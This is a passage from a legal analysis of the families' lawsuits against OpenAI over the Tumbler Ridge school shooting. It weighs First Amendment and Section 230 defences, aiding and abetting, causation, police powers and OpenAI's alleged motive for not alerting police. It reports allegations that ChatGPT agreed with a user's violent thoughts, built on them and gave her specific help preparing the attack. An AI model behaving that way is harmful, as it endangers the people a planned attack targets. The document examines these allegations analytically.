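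To get an early ruling in *Rice*, Paladin took the unusual step of conceding, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended the book to help criminals. OpenAI will never concede that. The judges thought a jury could have inferred the intention from the book and its marketing anyway, but few products are as openly criminal as a manual for hired killers. They also cautioned that, in some contexts, merely knowing that someone could misuse information may not be enough for liability. *Rice* therefore helps the families only if they can prove what OpenAI intended.

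### Are ChatGPT's replies speech?

People had composed the words and pictures in all of these cases. In *Garcia*, a language model had generated the text, and Judge Conway wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She found that the company had not explained why words strung together by such a model should qualify. She did accept that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights.

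Conway rejected the defence "at least for now", as AP (2025) put it. Because the case settled in January 2026, no appeal court will review her order. Corley can follow it, but she can equally say that OpenAI has now supplied the explanation Conway found missing.

Free-speech groups thought Conway was wrong. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) supported an early appeal and treated civil liability, like government regulation, as a threat to free speech. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), TechFreedom warns that governments could use control over AI output to rewrite the past and distort people's understanding of the present. That worry is serious because, if machine-written text were never speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor.

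*The Listener's First Amendment*, a student law review article (Dobson Santiago, 2026), tries to avoid the question of whether a machine can be a speaker by starting with the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, even though the foreign governments sending it may have had no First Amendment rights. On this view, a person can have a right to read a chatbot's replies whether or not the chatbot is a speaker.

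OpenAI may be unable to rely on the shooter's constitutional right to read the chatbot's replies, because the shooter was in Canada. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. OpenAI could instead argue that the replies express its own choices, or that a large verdict would force it to change what American users can read. The second argument seems stronger, since OpenAI runs much the same service in both countries.

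Conway's doubt about whether chatbot output is speech probably won't last, because denying it all First Amendment protection would have consequences that are too strange. But OpenAI would not win the case just because the output is speech. The First Amendment also covers a lawyer's letters, and the lawyer can still be liable for bad advice.

Courts would then have to separate design from content, as in the product claims, and this is hard to do for a chatbot. Dobson Santiago contrasts a lawnmower with no blade guard, which is defective whatever it communicates, with a chatbot built to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, which is defective because of what it writes. The families' best alternative design raises the same problem, because requiring ChatGPT to stop contributing to a violent scenario would restrict its words. Requiring OpenAI to send the chat to a human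 reviewer would not, so a judge could allow a claim based on the missing review while rejecting one based on the replies.

### Words and silence

The First Amendment defence could apply to some of the families' allegations but not others. The table groups the allegations by what the families say OpenAI did wrong.

| What the families blame | What it rests on | Could the First Amendment defence reach it? |
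|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not call the police | Silence | Probably not |
| OpenAI let the shooter open a second account | Control of access | Probably not, as a claim for damages |
| OpenAI gave no adequate warning about the product | Silence | Probably not, if the warning would be factual |
| OpenAI switched memory on by default | Design | Perhaps in part |
| ChatGPT agreed with violent thoughts and built on them | Words | Yes |
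| ChatGPT helped the shooter to prepare | Words | Yes, unless OpenAI intended to help a crime |

If ChatGPT had answered every message with a helpline number, the reviewers would still have read the shooter's side of the conversation, and the families could still complain that nobody called the police. The claim in the first row therefore doesn't depend on ChatGPT's words, so damages for it would not be punishment for what ChatGPT said.

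OpenAI might reply that a duty to report would force it to speak, which the First Amendment also restricts, but states have long required teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse, and courts have not treated those laws as a serious free-speech problem. A more plausible argument for OpenAI is Justice Clark's objection in *Tarasoff* that people confide less when they expect to be reported, but that is mostly a reason for a court not to create the duty in the first place.

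In the Florida case, the widow of a man killed in the shooting has told the court that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A plaintiff would be expected to use the word "conduct", but it fits a decision about calling the police much better than a complaint that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan.

The claims in the second row avoid the defence only when they seek money. In the California stalking case, Jane Doe asked for an order that would make OpenAI cut off the man's access, stop him from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill*, 2026). Such an order restricts what a person can read and write. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex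 offenders off social media. OpenAI can choose to ban a user, but a judge who orders a ban has to consider that user's rights.

Even if the First Amendment defence succeeds completely, it probably would not defeat the families' main negligence claim, which would then depend on whether OpenAI owed a duty of care. The product claims are more vulnerable to this defence, because many of them depend on what ChatGPT wrote.

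### Aiding and abetting a mass shooting

On the aiding-and-abetting count, the families allege that OpenAI and Altman had knowledge, gave substantial assistance, and acted with specific intent, that is, for the purpose of helping the attack.

California courts generally require actual knowledge of the particular wrong for aiding and abetting. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a bankruptcy trustee accused banks of helping a company's officers loot it. The appeal court held that alleging the banks knew of some kind of wrongdoing was too vague. It also described aiding and abetting as a conscious decision to take part in order to assist someone else's wrongful act. The families therefore have good reason to plead intent under state law, apart from the warning about knowledge in *Rice*.

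Assistance may be the easiest part to establish. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT gave the shooter very specific advice, and if that advice appears in the logs, a jury could find the assistance substantial.

The families need to show that someone at OpenAI knew about the plan while ChatGPT was still assisting with it, and the public facts do not show this. Before the June 2025 review, ChatGPT may have been helping, but no employee is known to have noticed. After the review, some employees allegedly knew that the shooter was dangerous, but OpenAI closed the account, which ended the help. ChatGPT may have resumed helping through the shooter's second account, but OpenAI says it did not know that account existed.

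The plaintiffs might argue that OpenAI knew everything stored on its computers. A court is unlikely to accept this, because the same reasoning would make an email provider a knowing participant in every crime its customers discuss. California's law against blaming an AI's autonomy does not help the plaintiffs much either. It prevents OpenAI from using that excuse, but the plaintiffs would still need to show that a human being knew and intended something.

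The Supreme Court considered similar problems in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal anti-terrorism law. They said the companies had known for years that the group was using their services, and that their algorithms had recommended its posts. The justices unanimously held that this was not aiding and abetting. The companies had treated the group like any other user and had no particular connection to the attack. The plaintiffs had also identified no duty to remove customers once the companies learned those customers were using the service for illegal ends.

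The ruling interprets a federal statute and does not bind a judge applying California law, but both draw on the same common-law tradition. The families can argue that the assistance was different, because ChatGPT wrote individual replies while Twitter's algorithms sorted other people's posts. Their case on knowledge is also stronger in one respect, since OpenAI's staff had reviewed this particular person's account. Their case on intent is no stronger, because OpenAI removed the account it knew about, which suggests it did not want the user to succeed.

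The remaining evidence of intent is the design of ChatGPT. OpenAI designed it for hundreds of millions of users and made many of its design choices before it had any reason to know who the shooter was. If the company knowingly made ChatGPT too agreeable because users liked it, that could show carelessness or even indifference to human life, but it could not easily show that OpenAI wanted to help one person attack a school.

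The Supreme Court rejected a similar inference in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico argued that American gun makers had aided drug cartels, partly by designing and marketing guns that appealed to cartel members. The justices unanimously held that the design and marketing did not show that the companies intended to help the cartels, since many law-abiding buyers liked the same guns.

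The families could answer that OpenAI must have known that, among so many users, somebody would use ChatGPT to prepare a killing. The law sometimes treats a person who is practically certain of a result as intending it, but courts usually require near-certainty about a particular victim or a small group. For example, a carmaker is practically certain that some of its cars will kill people, but nobody says it intends those deaths.

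Ordinary business can prove intent when a company directs it at someone it knows is doing wrong. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a drug company's conviction for conspiracy after it kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully have used and encouraged him to buy in bulk. The equivalent here would be an OpenAI employee who recognised the shooter on the second account, understood the plan and left the account open because the company wanted the usage. Nothing public suggests that this happened. Unless the families find such evidence, the count should fail, possibly on the motion to dismiss.

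### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from many lawsuits over what their users post. This defence is separate from the First Amendment, although *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026) calls it a First Amendment shield embedded in a statute. If Congress repealed Section 230, OpenAI would still have its constitutional argument.

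OpenAI does not appear to have invoked Section 230 in the Tumbler Ridge cases so far. It could still raise this defence, because a defendant does not normally lose it by leaving it out of a motion to dismiss. OpenAI reportedly listed the law among its defences in November 2025, in its answer to a suit by the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide. Altman had told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for this technology.

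Under the statute, a service cannot be treated as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider", and a content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If a user posts a threat on a message board, the board's owner can rely on the law because the user wrote the threat. No other user writes ChatGPT's replies. The model learned from other people's text and responds to a prompt, but it ordinarily produces a new sequence of words.

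OpenAI's best argument would be that the shooter supplied the ideas and ChatGPT only developed them. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) makes that argument difficult. The flatmate-finding site required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and the court held that it lost its Section 230 protection where it contributed materially to the alleged illegality. If ChatGPT added advice that was not in the shooter's messages, it contributed much more than Roommates.com did by asking those questions. Section 230 might still cover a passage that ChatGPT copied word for word from another website.

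Section 230 is also a poor fit for the claim that OpenAI failed to alert the police. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a modelling website knew two men were using the site to find victims but did not warn her. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because the owner could have warned her without editing or removing anything users had posted. OpenAI could likewise have called the RCMP without editing or removing any user's content.

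OpenAI could contradict itself by using both defences. Under Section 230 it would have to say that the replies were somebody else's information, while one version of its First Amendment argument treats them as its own expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court used similar reasoning against TikTok after a child died attempting a challenge from videos the app had recommended. It said that if a platform's recommendations are its own speech under the First Amendment, Section 230 does not protect them. OpenAI could avoid the contradiction by relying only on its users' right to read, but that argument may be weaker here because the user in these cases was in Canada.

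## Would a warning have prevented the shooting?

Even if OpenAI owed the people at the school a duty and broke it, the families must still prove that this caused the deaths and injuries. They make two causal claims, and a jury could accept either one and reject the other. The first is that a report to police in June 2025 would have stopped the attack, which depends mostly on what Canadian police, doctors and judges would have done with it. The second is that ChatGPT pushed the shooter towards the attack or helped her carry it out, which depends on what she already intended.

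### Substantial factors and superseding causes

California juries decide causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would think it contributed and that it was more than a remote or trivial factor. It does not have to be the only cause. The state Supreme Court endorsed this test in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old boy who drowned in a lake on an outing with another family. The jury found the adults negligent but decided that their negligence was not the "proximate cause" of his death. The court thought the phrase had probably misled jurors into looking for whatever happened closest to the drowning.

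Conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The families therefore have to show that a referral would more likely than not have prevented the shooting. In *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a case about a late diagnosis of lung cancer, a state appeal court refused to treat a lost chance of survival as sufficient. The families' claim about the police would therefore fail completely if a referral had a 40 per cent chance of saving the pupils, while a 60 per cent chance would be enough to prove causation.

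*Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001) is an example in which the missing precaution was a security measure. Three men attacked a delivery worker at an apartment complex, and she sued the owners for not providing guards and working gates. She lost because nobody had identified the men, who might have been residents with keys. The families know who the attacker was, but they too have to explain how the missing precaution would have hindered the attack.

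OpenAI could also argue that the shooter's decision to kill was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so extraordinary that the law no longer holds the earlier wrongdoer responsible. OpenAI would have to prove this. A crime usually does not count as a superseding cause if the defendant should have guarded against it. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), workers left a bulldozer unlocked on high ground, and drunk young men started it and could not stop it. The California Supreme Court held that the people responsible for the bulldozer could be liable for the damage because they had reason to expect that somebody would meddle with it.

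This defence is therefore weak against the claim about the police. If OpenAI's reviewers did conclude that the shooter was a credible threat, they feared a shooting. The defence is stronger against the product claims, because very few people who get agreeable replies from a chatbot go on to kill anyone.

### What the police already knew

The RCMP had dealt with the shooter well before OpenAI's software flagged her first account in June 2025. Dwayne McDonald, who commands the force in British Columbia, said officers had apprehended her on different occasions under the province's Mental Health Act and that she had gone into hospital "in some circumstances", according to the radio station 650 CKOM. In 2023 she spent weeks in treatment in Prince George. Officers last visited the home in the spring of 2025 over concerns about her mental health, including self-harm.

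OpenAI can argue that a referral would have added little, because police and doctors had already dealt with the shooter in person and police had at one point removed guns from her home. If those interventions did not prevent the attack, a report about alarming chats may not have either.

But the visits that police have described were about her mental health, and the one in spring 2025 was at least partly about harm to herself. The chats described gun violence against other people. No public evidence shows that the RCMP knew she was thinking about that, and knowing could have changed how officers saw her history. A suicidal teenager in a house with guns is already a serious worry, and writing about shooting people adds a possible danger to others. In such a small town, a report that summer might also have reached officers who remembered the family.

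### Where did the guns come from?

A few days after the attack, Global News (2026) reported that police had seized firearms from the family home "a couple of years ago" and returned them after someone successfully petitioned a court. Elenore Sturko, a former RCMP officer who sits in the provincial legislature, told CJDC-TV that owners have a legal right to apply to get seized guns back. The police called the petitioner the lawful owner. That rules out the shooter, who had held only a minor's licence, which let her borrow ordinary rifles and shotguns and had expired in 2024. Her mother had a valid licence.

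Whether the shooter used any of the returned guns is disputed:

- **The RCMP, February 2026:** Police had never seized the shotgun that they linked to the killings at the home. Nor had the RCMP seized the main gun from the school, and "its origin is unknown", according to the statement quoted by the Western Standard.
- **Bryant, as quoted by the FBI, October 2026:** James Bryant, the person accused of conspiring with the shooter, told officers that she had stolen guns and ammunition from the family's safe and hidden them in her room. The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) took this from an FBI agent's sworn complaint.
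- **A court filing, November 2026:** The RCMP had allegedly returned a gun that the shooter later used, according to Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge*.

The two later claims are compatible, since police could have returned the guns to their owner, who locked them in the safe, and the shooter could then have taken them. But these claims conflict with the RCMP's statement in February. One possible explanation is that officers found two guns at the school and the RCMP spoke only of the main one, so the returned gun could be the other. That is less convincing if, as the FBI's account suggests, the shooter planned to use the once-confiscated rifle.

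The RCMP may have been wrong. It made the statement three days after the attack, Canada does not register ordinary rifles, and somebody had modified this one. Police also cannot easily be sure they have never held a gun if they do not know where it came from. But much of the FBI's information comes from Bryant and from what the shooter told Bryant, and either could have been mistaken. The RCMP has not settled the matter. Its commissioner, Mike Duheme, wrote in September that details of the guns would stay secret during the investigation (Bronskill, 2026, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*).

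The date the guns were returned may matter even more than which gun the shooter used. A relative told the *Globe and Mail* that the guns came back roughly a month before the shooting. If so, police still had them in June 2025, and the judge who decided whether to return them could have seen a report from OpenAI. That would be the families' simplest argument that a call to police could have prevented the shooting, as long as the shooter used one of those guns. But it depends on one relative's memory, and police have said only that the guns went back "at a later point in time". If the owner got them back before June, officers would have needed grounds to seize them again.

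### What could the RCMP have done with a report?

Officers could have knocked on the door, asked the shooter about the chats and told her mother what was in them, all without any special legal power. If her mother had learned that she was writing about shooting people, she might have moved the guns or changed the lock on the safe. To do more against the family's wishes, the police would have needed a legal power, and the main ones differ a lot in how long they last.

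| Power | What it requires | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Apprehension under B.C.'s Mental Health Act | An apparent mental disorder and behaviour likely to endanger someone | Until a medical examination, then as long as doctors certify that detention is needed |
| Emergency prohibition order | A judge's view that the person should not have guns, for safety reasons | Up to 30 days |
| Seizure of guns, followed by a hearing | Evidence that it is unsafe for the person to have them | Permanent loss of the guns, and a ban of up to five years |
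| Peace bond, a court order to keep the peace | A reasonable fear that the person will seriously injure someone | Usually up to 12 months |

Anyone can ask a court for an emergency prohibition order, and the owner gets the guns back when it expires, according to the Government of Canada's *When an emergency prohibition order is made against you*. An order from June 2025 would have expired in the summer, about six months before the attack. A stay in hospital would probably have ended by then too, since doctors had released the shooter each time before. A peace bond or an order from a successful hearing about the guns could have lasted until February.

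Police can seize guns when the holder's mental or emotional state makes it unsafe to have them, and in urgent cases they do not need a warrant, as the Canadian law firm Strategic Criminal Defence explains. It is harder for the authorities to keep the guns. Law360 Canada's *Section 117.05 firearms hearing* describes how police took the guns of a woman called Dupree after her doctor reported that she had some suicidal thoughts. She had stopped taking her medication, but she was in therapy and had no criminal record, and her husband testified that she was no danger to herself or her family. The court refused to let the authorities keep her guns. A judge who knew only about the shooter's self-harm might have reached the same conclusion. Messages about killing other people would have made the case for keeping the guns much stronger.

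Banning the shooter from having guns might not have been enough, because the guns seem to have belonged to somebody else in the house. A ban on a teenager does not by itself remove guns that belong to her mother. A Canadian judge can restrict a licensed owner who lives with someone under a weapons ban, but the police would have had to get the ban first and then go back to court. A criminal charge would have been unlikely, since the offence of uttering threats is hard to apply to someone typing privately to software.

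The report would also have had to reach the right officers. After the attack, the FBI told the RCMP about the shooter's two ChatGPT accounts, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns*. A report in June 2025 might have taken the same route, from OpenAI to the FBI, then to the RCMP and finally to its small detachment in Tumbler Ridge.

Warnings in other cases have had mixed results. In May 2023 the FBI passed tips about online threats of a school shooting to a sheriff's office in Georgia. Deputies interviewed a 13-year-old boy, who denied making the threats, and his father, who said there were hunting guns in the house. The deputies took no further action. Sixteen months later police arrested the boy over the killing of four people at Apalachee High School. But a 2021 US Secret Service study examined 67 plots against American schools that had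 been stopped, usually because someone noticed something worrying and told a person in authority. Some of those plotters might never have acted, so the study can't show how often a report saves lives, but it does show that police and schools can sometimes use one to stop a plot.

The families' claim can be broken into steps, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that local officers would have taken the report seriously, a 70 per cent chance that they would then have kept the guns away from the shooter until February, and a 70 per cent chance that she would not have found another weapon or another way to attack. The chance of all three is about 39 per cent, so the families would lose. If each figure is 85 per cent, the chance rises to about 61 per cent and they would win. A report might also have prevented the shooting by alarming the shooter's mother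 or getting the shooter a better doctor.

On the present evidence, the claim that a warning would have prevented the shooting looks about as likely to be right as wrong. It is strong if the police still had the guns in June 2025 and the shooter later used one of them. It is much weaker if the RCMP's February statement is right. For now, the families only have to show that the claim is plausible, and they probably can.

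### Did ChatGPT push the shooter towards violence?

The shooter's interest in guns and her mental illness predated the chats that OpenAI's software flagged. Around 2022 her mother promoted a YouTube channel, writing that her child posted there about hunting and guns. In October 2023 the shooter had what she later called a complete break from reality after taking psychedelic mushrooms. On TikTok she reposted videos of a person who had killed six people at a Nashville school. About five months before the attack, she joined a website devoted to footage of real deaths, where she looked at another school shooter's profile. Roblox said she had also built a game on its gaming platform that simulated a mall shooting.

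None of this rules out ChatGPT as a substantial factor, because a harm can have several, and agreeable replies may have the most effect on troubled users. But it makes it hard for the families to argue that without ChatGPT she would not have wanted to attack anyone. Their argument is easier if they set her motives aside and focus on practical help. Someone who has already decided to kill may still need information or reassurance. If ChatGPT supplied something she could not easily have found elsewhere, it could have contributed to the attack even if it did not inspire it.

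Dated chat logs would help to separate these possibilities. If her messages became more specific after particular replies, the families could point to that pattern. If she already had a plan and used ChatGPT like a search engine, OpenAI could argue that she would have quickly found the same facts elsewhere. Even a clear pattern might not show that the replies influenced her, since someone who is getting worse for other reasons will also write more disturbing messages over time.

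### The case against James Bryant

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old Bellingham resident, with conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country. Bryant also goes by Melody and uses female pronouns. According to the FBI agent's complaint, she and the shooter met in 2023 on Omegle, a website that paired strangers for video chats. The agent alleges that they discussed and coordinated the attack in private messages on Discord, a chat service, from November 2025 until the day it happened.

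The agent alleges that Bryant helped set up an attempted livestream of the killings, advised the shooter on where to attack and sent her money (Owen, 2026, *Alleged Tumbler Ridge mass shooting conspirator set to enter plea*). According to the same article, Bryant had at some point tried to talk the shooter out of it but never contacted the police.

Bryant pleaded not guilty on October 22, a week after a grand jury indicted her, according to Owen's *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court* (2026). The trial, first planned for December, is now due in 2027. The charge is unproven, and her lawyers say that prosecutors have misconstrued the nearly 74,000 texts she exchanged with the shooter (The Canadian Press' *U.S. prosecution opposes release of alleged co-conspirator in B.C. mass shooting* (2026)). On December 7 prosecutors confirmed that Judge Kymberly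 Evanson had ordered her kept in custody until the trial (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders alleged Tumbler Ridge shooting co-conspirator to remain in custody* (2026)).

If the allegations are true, OpenAI has a rival explanation for the shooting. Prosecutors say the shooter told Bryant the day before the attack that she did not want to go ahead unless she knew "for certain" that someone would livestream it. A jury could conclude that a friend's promise mattered far more than anything a chatbot wrote. OpenAI also relies on evidence about the shooter's life outside ChatGPT to argue that the lawsuits belong in Canada.

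The families can use the same messages to argue that the police would have had plenty of evidence to find. The shooter discussed her plans in writing with another person for about three months. On January 6, according to the complaint, she asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall, and Bryant reassured her. That suggests the shooter thought a report could stop her.

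But the dates weaken this argument. The messages behind the charge begin in November, so officers who looked into the shooter in June 2025 could not have found them. They might have found earlier messages, since the two had known each other for about two years, but nobody has shown publicly that those mentioned an attack. To find the November messages, the police would have needed to keep watching her into the winter or receive a second report. Reading someone's private messages also takes legal authority and a lot of work. In July 2026, five months after eight people died, the RCMP was still collecting and analysing data from the shooter's devices and accounts with help from the FBI, according to its *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation and recent announcement* (2026). A local detachment would not have made that effort over one worrying report.

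The January message also supports OpenAI's view that an attack was not imminent in June. If the shooter was still choosing between a mall and the school in January, she is unlikely to have had a settled plan to attack the school seven months earlier. The families would do better to use the Discord evidence in their argument about the second account. If the shooter was discussing the same plans with ChatGPT that winter, OpenAI may have had current evidence of them and missed it.

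Bryant's alleged role could also reduce what OpenAI has to pay, even if the families win on causation. In California, a jury can divide fault among everyone who contributed to the harm, including people who are not defendants. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer outside a bar. The jury put 75 per cent of the fault on the attacker, 20 per cent on the bar and 5 per cent on the customer, and the bar had to pay only its share of the damages for pain and suffering.

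A jury here would almost certainly put much of the fault on the shooter, and perhaps some on Bryant. If it put 10 per cent on OpenAI for negligence, OpenAI would owe a tenth of what the jury awarded for the loss of a child's companionship, which is most of what bereaved parents can claim. But a defendant who is only partly at fault can be made to pay all of the financial losses, such as medical bills. The cost of Maya Gebala's lifetime care is a financial loss, so blaming Bryant would save OpenAI much less in her case than in the others.

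## Did OpenAI stay silent to hide violent uses of ChatGPT?

The families can win on negligence without showing why OpenAI didn't call the police, because negligence doesn't depend on motive. Motive does matter for punitive damages, which California courts can award for "malice", including despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. A company that ignored a known danger to protect its share price would fit that description much better than one that misjudged some alarming messages.

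In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a state appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a teenager badly burned in a Ford Pinto. The jury had awarded $125 million, but the trial judge reduced it. There was evidence that managers had known the fuel tank was dangerous and had put off cheap repairs to save money. The families accuse OpenAI of a similar calculation.

### The alleged motive

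In the April suits, the families allege that OpenAI's leaders feared a report to the RCMP "would set a precedent", according to Legal Newsline. In their account, OpenAI would then have to tell the police every time its safety team found a user planning violence, and would need a dedicated team to do it. The public would learn how often this happened and conclude that ChatGPT was dangerous. That would threaten a stock market listing with potentially more than a trillion dollars at stake. The families call the decision "a question of corporate survival".

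Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, has made the accusation more broadly. According to NeuronFeed, he told Ars Technica that OpenAI's goal was to "reduce the number of visible incidents" in which ChatGPT caused deaths, and argued that most such violence would never be traced to the chatbot without whistleblowers. His firm had suspected something similar before it filed the April suits. Its *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* said the firm had asked how many other situations OpenAI had known about and "decided to bury".

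The parts of this accusation have very different support.

| What the plaintiffs allege | What it rests on so far |
|---|---|
| Employees urged a call to the police and leaders refused | The *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources; OpenAI confirms that it considered a referral |
| One referral would have led to many more | Inference |
| Leaders feared that the public would learn how often users plan violence | Inference |
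| A stock market listing was at stake | Reports of a planned listing; its link to the June 2025 decision is inference |
| Chris Lehane or someone under him made the decision, and Altman ratified it | Pleaded "on information and belief"; OpenAI denies that Lehane was involved |

OpenAI was already reporting users to the police, which weakens the precedent argument. It typically made 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of a later *Journal* article.

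A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so even 30 referrals a year would be about one for every 27 million users. If OpenAI had reported a threat that seemed credible but not imminent, it would have had trouble explaining why it did not report the next one like it, and its leaders may well have worried about that. This would amount to concealment only if they were worried about publicity, and they could instead have been worried about the work involved or about reporting many people, most of them harmless.

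A referral probably wouldn't have become public either. Police don't usually announce the tips they receive, and the number of OpenAI's referrals seems to have attracted little notice until the *Journal* reported it. The families can answer that chats do become public once somebody is charged. Prosecutors in Tampa, for example, quoted a double-murder suspect's ChatGPT messages in charging documents, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts*. Still, helping to stop a school shooting would have been good publicity for OpenAI. Silence was the riskier choice for the company's image, although leaders who thought an attack unlikely might not have recognized that.

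The timing is also a problem for the families, who seem to attribute OpenAI's June 2025 decision not to call the police to a stock market listing that became a prominent prospect only months later. Reuters first reported preparations for a listing, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, in October 2025. The $852 billion valuation that NeuronFeed cites dates from 2026. When leaders made the decision, investors had most recently valued the company at $300 billion. Executives may have discussed a listing before the Reuters report, and internal documents could show it.

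OpenAI's corporate restructuring is a possible motive that fits the timing better. In June 2025 the company was trying to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have obstructed the change. SoftBank, its main new investor, could cut its investment sharply if OpenAI did not finish by the end of the year. Bad news about safety would have been unwelcome. No public evidence connects the restructuring to the shooter's account either.

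O'Leary suggested in her letter that OpenAI loosened its referral criteria before the attack. If so, the company chose to make more referrals when nobody outside it was asking about this case. That is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it saw referrals as a threat to its survival. However, the timing is OpenAI's own account, and O'Leary gave no exact date.

### What OpenAI had already published

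If OpenAI was hiding misuse of ChatGPT, it was hiding only some of it. It had published reports on hackers, fraudsters and propagandists since early 2024, including one in June 2025, the month it closed the first account. The reports describe tactics and bans. They also make OpenAI look vigilant, which is presumably one reason it publishes them. They are mostly about organised groups, so a lone teenager writing about a shooting would have been an unusual case to include.

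The figures on child exploitation fit the families' theory less well. OpenAI disclosed that it sent 75,027 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same period of 2024. This shows that the company could report users in very large numbers, and publish the total, without ruining its business. American law requires these reports, though, so they don't show that OpenAI would make others voluntarily.

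In August 2025, OpenAI also said publicly that it sent conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. This was two months after the decision about the shooter and nearly six months before the attack. OpenAI had therefore largely disclosed the alleged secret, that it sometimes identified its own users as dangerous.

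In October, OpenAI published estimates that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, which is 1.2 million people if there were 800 million users. Another 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A company willing to publish those numbers seems unlikely to have thought that one report to the RCMP endangered its existence.

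The families could reasonably reply that OpenAI was under pressure when it published both the August explanation and the October estimates. The first appeared on the day the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, and the second appeared after that. They could also reply that OpenAI gave no comparable estimate for violence against other people and didn't say how many users it had referred to the police for threatening such violence. Of everything in OpenAI's public record, this omission best supports the claim of concealment. But OpenAI might also have omitted the figures because nobody had yet demanded them, or because violent intent is difficult to count when so many users write fiction.

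### Three earlier attacks

OpenAI had reason to know before June 2025 that people could use ChatGPT while preparing violence. On January 1, 2025, a soldier's vehicle exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel, and within a week police announced that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. In April, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, an attack that has since led to lawsuits and a criminal investigation of OpenAI. In May, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after reportedly using ChatGPT for months to prepare.

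These attacks gave OpenAI what lawyers call notice, meaning information that should have made it take the risk seriously, only once it learned of ChatGPT's role in them. Las Vegas clearly counts, because the police described that role at a press conference. OpenAI says it later shared the relevant chats from the Florida case with the police, Particle.news reported. If it found those chats within weeks of the shooting, its investigators already knew about a campus gunman's account when they reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's. The Finnish attack was only weeks old in June, and OpenAI may not have known about the related chats.

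Notice of this kind makes a school shooting easier to foresee in general, but is less useful for predicting whether this user would commit one.

The Las Vegas attack is also evidence against the alleged motive. ChatGPT's part in it was international news, yet OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $300 billion in March 2025. OpenAI's leaders had just seen the company withstand the kind of publicity that the families accuse them of being desperate to avoid.

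### Did the communications staff decide?

In the September suits, the plaintiffs shifted the accusation from OpenAI's leaders in general to Lehane's global affairs team. They allege that Lehane and Altman approve decisions on whether to refer safety concerns to the police, Bond reported. Edelson said that Lehane, who is not a defendant, was thinking about the "political and public relations fallout" instead of the community's safety. Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who oversees the investigators, denied that such factors played any part.

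The plaintiffs' claim about approvals should be fairly easy to check. At 15 to 30 referrals a year, somebody was approving one every two or three weeks. The emails would show whether Lehane or Altman routinely saw the referrals. If neither did, the plaintiffs would have to explain why this case was an exception.

An email from the communications staff would not necessarily show that OpenAI stayed silent to hide violent uses of ChatGPT. Companies commonly tell their communications staff about anything that might reach the press, and global affairs also handles relations with governments, so it would be normal to consult them about contacting a foreign police force. It would be much worse for OpenAI if someone had written that the reviewers were right about the danger but that calling the police would look bad.

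The plaintiffs also had a legal reason to write that Altman "ratified" the decision. Under California law, a company owes punitive damages for an employee's malice only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct, authorised or ratified it, or knowingly kept on a dangerous employee. If a mid-level lawyer made the decision alone, the families could still recover ordinary damages, but not Edelson's billion dollars.

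Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told NPR that the only people who examine AI companies' safety systems are those who profit from the technology. He describes the conflict of interest fairly, and it would exist even if every executive had acted in good faith. But the work he described took place the year before the shooter's account was flagged, and his remarks to NPR include no first-hand account of OpenAI's decision about it.

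### Was privacy the real reason?

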